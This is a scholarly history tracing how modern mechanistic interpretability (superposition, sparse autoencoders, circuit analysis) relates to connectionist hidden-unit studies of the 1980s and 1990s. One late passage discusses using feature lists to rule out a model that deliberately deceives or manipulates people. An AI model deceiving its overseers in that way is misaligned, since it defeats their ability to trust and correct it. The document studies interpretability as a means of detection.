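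In 1990 Derek Besner and his colleagues found that the same model was much worse than people at pronouncing invented words. In 1996 Plaut, McClelland, Seidenberg and Karalyn Patterson trained networks with better codes for letters and sounds, and these read invented words about as well as people do. The earlier model's failure had therefore come largely from its codes, not from its use of a single mechanism. Some of its successes might also have depended on details that nobody regarded as part of the theory.

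In an interview quoted by The Conversation, Rumelhart had said something similar about the models he built with McClelland before backpropagation: "We didn't understand why they worked or why they didn't work."

Green contrasted the units of a network with the parts of other theories and models. Each gene in Gregor Mendel's theory accounted for a particular trait, and removing a rule from a grammar program would make its sentences go wrong in a predictable way. Nobody can give a similar reason for including unit 123 of a network, and the network would probably work just as well without it. Green also imagined a historian who trains a network with 72 hidden units to predict the outcome of political uprisings. The predictions are excellent, but the historian has learned almost nothing about revolutions unless he can interpret what happens between input and output.

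Green thought connectionists could escape this problem only by treating networks as literal models of the brain, which would require every unit to behave like a neuron. But the units in most networks excite some of their neighbours and inhibit others, which few neurons in mammals do.

### Replies to McCloskey and Green

Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, replied that scientists, not models, propose theories. A researcher experiments with a network, works out which of its properties matter, and presents the theory in an article explaining them. His example was Plaut and Shallice's work on deep dyslexia, which traced the pattern of errors to attractors rather than to the details of the network's design. The theory is therefore about attractors, not individual units, and is more general than Green allowed. Seidenberg (1993), in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory*,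 likewise distinguished between implementing an existing theory in a network and drawing on connectionism for a few general principles that apply in many areas.

Goldsmith's reply is convincing for the networks that researchers had analysed in this way, but McCloskey's point still holds for the others. Goldsmith accepted that modellers could and should do much more of this analysis.

McCloskey suggested treating networks as scientists treat laboratory animals. Researchers can damage a network, record from every unit and control everything it learns, none of which they can do with people. Green objected that networks lack the connection to humans that makes rats useful. Rats share much of their physiology and evolutionary history with humans, so there is reason to expect the same laws of learning in both. He also denied that experiments on networks are really empirical, because a network's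 behaviour follows mathematically from its weights and inputs.

The objection about resemblance is strong when a researcher applies findings about networks to people, but it matters less when the network serves as a counterexample. Hinton and Shallice did not need their network to resemble a patient's brain to refute the assumption that deep dyslexia requires several injuries. The mathematical objection proves little, because people can know a formula without having worked out its consequences. Bodén and Blair could not have predicted from the equations alone how many of their networks would count by spiralling.

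Green also went too far in calling the units of such networks "strictly speaking, uninterpretable". His own network learned 80% of the standard transformations of propositional logic and then performed the other 20% correctly. He said nobody could describe its hidden layer in logical terms. But Berkeley, Dawson and their colleagues had already found interpretable bands of activity in a network that classified logical arguments, although that network used a different kind of unit.

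This debate probably did not drive researchers away from interpretation. McCloskey published in 1991, and connectionist modelling flourished for the rest of the decade. His argument and Green's both imply that an unexplained network has little scientific value, which gives cognitive scientists a reason to interpret networks more thoroughly. The debate may have discouraged some psychologists from building networks at all, but that is conjecture.

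### When deep networks returned

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton used a deep network, now called AlexNet, to win the ImageNet competition, in which programs name the objects in photographs. Its five best guesses missed the right answer for 15.3% of the pictures, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Bau describes this as an earthquake for interpretability. Engineers now had a strong reason to use models with many layers of hidden units, so methods for explaining a network after training became more urgent.

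AlexNet had about 60 million weights, 25,000 times as many as Hinton's digit reader and too many to print. Researchers could still inspect the first layer directly, and the paper includes a picture of its 96 filters, small sets of weights applied at every position in an image. The network was divided between two graphics processors, and the filters on one mostly ignored colour while those on the other mostly responded to it. Krizhevsky and his colleagues reported that this division appeared in every run, whatever the random starting weights. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had made the same check with three copies of NETtalk.

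For deeper layers, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced a method in 2013 that traces a unit's activity back to the parts of an image that caused it. The resulting pictures showed edges and colours in the early layers, then textures, and eventually parts of objects and whole objects. Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across an image and recorded how much the score for the correct class fell at each position. This test applies Mozer and Smolensky's idea of relevance to patches of the input. The pictures also revealed flaws in AlexNet's early layers, and after Zeiler and Fergus made the filters smaller and more closely spaced, the network's benchmark accuracy improved.

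In the same year, Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman published saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the score S for a class. For pixel p, the value is

Mₚ = max over colours c of |∂S/∂xₚ꜀|

where xₚ꜀ is the amount of colour c in the pixel. This is essentially the derivative method that Gevrey and her colleagues had tested on trout nests ten years earlier. The precedent that Simonyan and his colleagues mention is a 2010 paper by David Baehrens and others about explaining individual classifications. Like skeletonization's estimates of relevance, the maps rely on first derivatives, so they can miss a pixel whose effect is saturated.

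It is unclear why researchers took so little from the older analyses. Most of those analyses had appeared in cognitive science books and journals, while the new methods came from computer vision. Bau also suggests that computer scientists were not used to open-ended exploration of a finished system. The separation was not complete, however, since Hinton, who had drawn the weight diagrams of the family-tree network in 1986, also co-authored the AlexNet paper.

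## What mechanistic interpretability inherited, rediscovered and ignored

Hinton worked in both the connectionist and deep learning periods, but that alone does not show that he carried a method from one to the other. This section counts a method as inherited if the later paper cites the early work, shares an author with it, or acknowledges its influence in some other way. A method or finding counts as rediscovered if later researchers reached it without such a link. A result or warning counts as ignored if it was already in print and relevant to their work, but they did not use it.

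This test can establish inheritance but cannot rule it out, because authors don't always cite ideas they picked up from a textbook or a talk, and an idea can pass through so many papers that nobody cites the original. "Rediscovered" therefore means only that the published record shows no link.

### What the founding texts cite

Mechanistic interpretability took much of its vocabulary from four texts, all co-written by Chris Olah. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) examined single neurons and weights in InceptionV1, a network that labels photographs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) analyzed transformers, the type of network behind language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) studied how small networks store more features than they have dimensions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023)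 used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a one-layer language model.

The reference list of *Zoom In* has 44 entries, none from between 1962 and 2001, so it includes none of the hidden-unit studies of the 1980s and 1990s. The two entries from 1962 are Hubel and Wiesel's paper on the cat's visual cortex and Thomas Kuhn's book on scientific revolutions. Hinton is an author of three entries, all from 2012 or later.

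Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they draw on vision research. They give seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves, and they describe three of their methods as classic in visual neuroscience: collecting the pictures that excite a neuron, testing it with artificial pictures, and measuring how its response changes as a curve rotates. Another argument is that the neurons these detectors feed into respond to shapes containing curves, such as circles and spirals. Lehky and Sejnowski had recommended the same check in 1988, when they argued that a cell's projective field matters as much as its receptive field.

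Olah and colleagues also arrived at superposition by observation. They found a neuron that detects cars, and saw that the next layer spreads this feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They reasoned that later layers can still recover it as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. In 1986, the PDP chapter on distributed representations had given a similar condition for sharing units.

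The first version of *Toy Models* has 57 references, two of them from the 1980s and 1990s: a 1989 article on local and distributed codes by the vision scientist Simon Thorpe, and a 1997 paper on sparse coding by Bruno Olshausen and David Field. The list also includes two papers by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli on the theory of deep linear networks, which explains the order of learning in Rumelhart's semantic network. Elhage and colleagues refer readers to this theory for a proof that a linear network never benefits from superposition. McClelland's work links the PDP group directly to mechanistic interpretability.

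Another entry is a review of distributed representations by Tony Plate, who once warned Elman about averaging his hidden vectors. Elhage and colleagues cite it in a footnote on the binding problem (the question of which features belong together), which they say their work does not engage with.

The programme's central assumption is that features are directions. If feature i has strength xᵢ and direction Wᵢ, the activation vector is

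h = Σᵢ xᵢWᵢ

Elhage and colleagues called this property linearity. They had not found a term for it in the literature on distributed codes, and said this might be due to their own ignorance. Smolensky's 1990 tensor products have the same form, with one direction for each pairing of an item and a role. Smolensky is not in their reference list, so this is a rediscovery by the test.

After Elhage and colleagues published "Toy Models of Superposition", readers pointed out related work missing from it. The first version traced superposition to research on neurons with several unrelated meanings. The revised version names a study of word vectors by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, which appeared about thirty years after the PDP chapter, as the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that Elhage and colleagues knew of. In his 2023 note on distributed representations, Olah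 disclaims "a comprehensive knowledge of work on neural coding or connectionism", makes no claim to novelty and asks readers for references.

Much of the note builds on Thorpe's example of neurons that represent four shapes in four colours. A local code needs 16 neurons, one for each coloured shape. A code with separate neurons for shapes and colours needs eight, and a dense code, which gives each item its own on-off pattern, needs four. Olah points out that a linear probe for "red" would succeed on the local code by adding up the four neurons for red shapes, although the code has no feature for red. This warning applies equally to the probes that researchers now train on language models.

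### Sparse coding, from photographs to language models

The sparse autoencoder has a well-documented ancestry, and it comes from vision science rather than the analysis of hidden units. In 1996 Olshausen and Field asked why many cells in the visual cortex respond to short edges at particular angles. They supposed that the brain describes each image with few active cells, an idea that goes back to Barlow. Their program represented a small patch I of a nature photograph as a sum of learned patterns φᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and it adjusted both to minimise

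Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the error over all the pixels. The second is a penalty that grows with the size of each strength, which favors using few patterns at a time, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The learned patterns were short edges, each at its own position and angle, like those the cells respond to most strongly. PCA, which Elman had used on his hidden vectors, instead gives patterns that spread across the whole patch.

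Engineers worked on the same problem under the name dictionary learning. Their classic algorithms alternate between finding the best strengths for a fixed set of patterns and improving the patterns for fixed strengths. Arora and his colleagues applied the idea to language. They proposed that the vector for a word with several meanings, such as "tie", is a weighted sum of vectors for its senses, and that these are in turn built from a smaller stock of "atoms of discourse".

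Elhage and colleagues suggested using sparse coding to find the features that a language model holds in superposition. They noted that this reverses its usual role in neuroscience, where the neurons themselves are the sparse code for an image. In a language model, the neurons mix features together, and the analyst tries to recover the sparse code from them. They expected scale to be a serious obstacle, since the data might cover millions of neurons and billions of words or word fragments, and the dictionary might need to be a thousand times larger than the layer.

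Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, of the company Conjecture, tried a simpler method on artificial data with known features. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which calculates the strengths in a single step instead of searching for the best ones for each input:

f = ReLU(Vh + c), h′ = Df + d

h is the activation vector, f is the list of feature strengths, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the squared difference between h and its reconstruction h′, plus λ times the sum of the strengths. The autoencoder recovered the known features almost exactly, but the first results on a small language model were inconclusive.

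A small invented case shows what the penalty does. Suppose that the activation vector is (1, 1) and the dictionary contains three directions of length 1:

A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (0.71, 0.71)

With λ = 0.2, the best description using A and B gives each a strength of 0.9. The squared error is 0.02 and the penalty is 0.36, for a total of 0.38. The best description using C alone gives it a strength of 1.31, for a total of 0.27, so training favours C. Training also sets the strength about 0.1 too low, because a slightly weaker feature has a smaller penalty.

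If the network's real features are A and B and both are active, the autoencoder can merge them into a single feature that the network doesn't have. This is most likely when features often occur together, as they do in a network that represents things by combining features. Olshausen and Field could compare their patterns with recordings from real cells, but there is no such independent check for a language model, because nobody has a list of its true features.

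Two groups soon applied the method to language models. One, which included Sharkey, published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). The other, at Anthropic, published *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken and colleagues, 2023), in which they broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Trenton Bricken was one of the readers who had pointed out work missing from *Toy Models*. He had also studied sparse distributed memory, a model of human memory that Pentti Kanerva proposed in the 1980s. The summary of *Towards Monosemanticity* places the research in a line of earlier efforts in neuroscience, machine learning and statistics, but does not mention psychology or cognitive science.

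Connectionist ideas were closer to mechanistic interpretability than this history suggests. Kanerva and Olshausen co-wrote, with Kleyko, Davies and colleagues, a 2021 review of vector symbolic architectures, which store and manipulate symbols as very long vectors and grew partly out of Smolensky's and Plate's work. Kleyko and colleagues call the distinguishing feature of these architectures "computing in superposition". A year later, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to calculate the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. This normally takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. When the features were sparse enough, the network calculated absolute values for more features than it had neurons.

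Olshausen was also among the neuroscientists whom Olah and colleagues had thanked in 2020, and Olah had given an informal talk at the Redwood Center for Neuroscience, the Berkeley institute that Olshausen directed. These contacts show that the sparse-coding researchers and the new interpretability researchers knew each other, but not who took which idea from whom.

### Verdicts on the individual cases

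The table applies the test to cases where citations or authorship give some evidence:

| Early work | Later counterpart | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laakso and Cottrell's correlation of distances | Centred kernel alignment | Inherited | Kornblith, Hinton and colleagues cite it |
| Order of learning in Rumelhart's network | Theory of deep linear networks | Inherited | McClelland worked on both |
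| State machines from recurrent networks | The same, after the return of deep learning | Inherited | Giles worked on both |
| Hinton's weight diagrams | Circuits read from weights | Rediscovered | *Zoom In* cites no hidden-unit studies |
| Projective fields | Checking which later neurons use a feature | Rediscovered | Same reference list |
| Relevance and saliency | Attribution patching | Rediscovered | Related-work reviews from 2026 omit the pruning papers |
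| PDP calculation of when sharing units is safe | Sparsity as the condition for superposition | Rediscovered | First version of *Toy Models* cites Thorpe and Plate, not the PDP chapter |
| Binding problem | Several features active at once | Ignored in 2022 | A footnote sets it aside |
| Untrained network as a baseline | Tests of what a neuron detects | Ignored in 2020 | Not among the seven arguments about curve detectors |
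| No matching units in three copies of NETtalk | Claim that features are universal | Ignored in 2020 | *Zoom In* cites only later comparisons |
| Fidelity and other criteria for extracted rules | Standards for judging interpretations | Ignored in 2020 | *Zoom In* discusses benchmarks and user studies instead |

In the three cases of inheritance, the researchers either stayed in the field or developed a numerical method that others could reuse. The conclusions about Hinton's diagrams and projective fields are less certain because they rest on a single reference list. The conclusion about superposition applies only to the calculation, because Elhage and colleagues acknowledge the general idea of a distributed code and do not present superposition as new.

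Elman's work does not fit neatly into the table, because later researchers inherited his network without his analysis. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig found that the difference between two word vectors can carry a meaning, such as male–female or singular–plural. They took the vectors from a recurrent language model descended from Elman's design. Elhage and colleagues cite this result as evidence that features are directions, and Olah calls it a classic example. Their account omits an earlier version of the same idea, Elman's claim in the 1990s that subject and object uses of nouns differ along a common dimension.

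The NETtalk result seems to conflict with the claim that the same features form in different networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four well-known vision networks and in others they trained from scratch, but they called their evidence anecdotal. Both results could be right. Vision networks apply the same small filters at every position, a constraint that NETtalk's weights did not have, and edges and curves are useful in almost any picture.

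The criteria for judging extracted rules are another missed opportunity. Olah and colleagues described interpretability as a field without agreed objects of study, methods or ways to evaluate results. The 1995 rule-extraction survey had already proposed four measures, including fidelity. These do not transfer directly, since a statement about one neuron does not predict a network's answers. But the survey's requirement that results be consistent across training sessions is also reasonable for sparse autoencoders, and Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that many would fail it.

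### What the later work added

Early researchers damaged networks and occasionally set a hidden vector by hand, as Rumelhart did in his sparrow test. Mechanistic interpretability made such interventions routine. Olah and colleagues argue that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. For the last of their seven arguments, they wrote new weights for the curve detectors by hand, following their own account of the circuit, and the result behaved much like the original. Rebuilding a circuit this way is a far more demanding test than labelling a unit from a diagram.

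Neel Nanda describes another strong test, using the game of Othello, in a comment published with *Toy Models*. Martin Wattenberg and colleagues had trained a transformer to predict legal moves in randomly generated games. A probe with a hidden layer could classify each square as empty, black or white from the activations. When the researchers changed the activations until the probe's output matched a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board, even if no real game could have reached it. But linear probes could not recover the board, which was evidence against the idea that features are directions.

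Olah suggested that the network might be using different features, and Nanda found that it was. The network plays both sides, so it records whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A piece is black if it belongs to the player about to move and black is to move, or if neither is true. This has the same structure as exclusive-or, so a linear probe for black fails when it covers both players' moves. A linear probe for the new features worked, and shifting the activations along the probe's directions changed the network's moves to match the edited board.

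Computers now also write descriptions of what individual units do. Sejnowski and Rosenberg looked through NETtalk's 80 hidden units by eye. Olah and colleagues report spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons, which is feasible for one vision network but not for a dictionary with millions of features. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had the language model GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. They scored each description by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activity, and most scored poorly.

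Another difference is that the connectionists made the networks they analysed. Elman wrote the grammar, chose the word codes and trained the network himself, and Hinton drew up both family trees. Today's analysts usually study models that other people trained for other purposes, on more text than anyone could read. They cannot compare a feature with the rule that generated the data, since nobody wrote one. Elhage and colleagues used small networks with artificial features for this reason, returning to the connectionists' way of working.

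Safety is now a major reason for studying the internals of neural networks, but the psychologists, neuroscientists and engineers who did so in the 1980s did not give it as one. Elhage and colleagues want grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, and they hope to get them by listing all its features. They would want to show that no feature for deception takes part in certain circuits, rather than that the model has no such feature, because any model that understands people needs to represent deception.

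Guaranteeing that a model never does something is much harder than meeting the goals of the early work, because a guarantee based on a list of the model's features fails if the list omits one relevant feature. Elman could learn something by plotting four sentences on two components, even if he missed other components.

### How researchers describe the relation

Practitioners have mostly presented the field as new. Olah and colleagues compare it to the early days of the microscope, which they say languished as a scientific tool for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he saw through one. They acknowledge that their claims about features and universality are not entirely new, but the precedents they discuss come from deep learning.

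A forum post, *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, argues more explicitly for a break. It describes the older discussion as more conceptual or theoretical, and says the modern one began when people looked inside neural networks. Its example is a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who found that single neurons in vision networks seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. The contrast is fair to much of the debate over grandmother cells, but it overlooks the mixed roles that Sejnowski and Rosenberg had found in NETtalk's units.

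Teachers have been more willing to stress continuity with connectionism. In *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, a chapter for his university course, Bau (2024) introduces the subject through the hypothesis that each neuron stands for one concept, then turns to Hinton and McClelland.

Adam Davies and Ashkan Khakzar argue in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) that interpretability is ready for a change like the one in which psychologists moved from studying only behaviour to studying mental representations and processes. They distinguish research on what a network represents from research on the algorithms it runs. By this division, the analysis of clusters in NETtalk is research on representations, and Wiles and Elman's analysis of counting networks is research on algorithms. The comparison with psychology is helpful, but it treats cognitive science mainly as a parallel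 case, although some cognitive scientists had already been analysing neural networks.

Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe describe a more recent split in *Mechanistic?* (2024). Researchers in language processing were already studying the insides of their models when a separate community formed around the word "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that this divide led to confusion over the word, which now has several technical and cultural meanings. If researchers could overlook colleagues' work on similar models from a few years earlier, it is not surprising that they also neglected psychology books from the 1980s.

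*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and checking the descriptions. Most of the hidden-unit studies completed the first two. Fewer went on to check their descriptions, as the lesion studies and Rumelhart's sparrow test did.

The older work probably has more to teach through its warnings than through its formulas. No method from the 1980s would have found thousands of features in a language model, and people who needed the formula for relevance worked it out again with a line of calculus. Warnings, however, are easy to miss until something goes wrong. One concerns the binding problem. A list of active features does not record which of them belong together, and a larger dictionary does not help unless it has features for the combinations.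 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied this problem in 2023 and found that language models add matching vectors to the items that belong together. Smolensky's roles did a similar job, though he multiplied the vectors instead of adding them.
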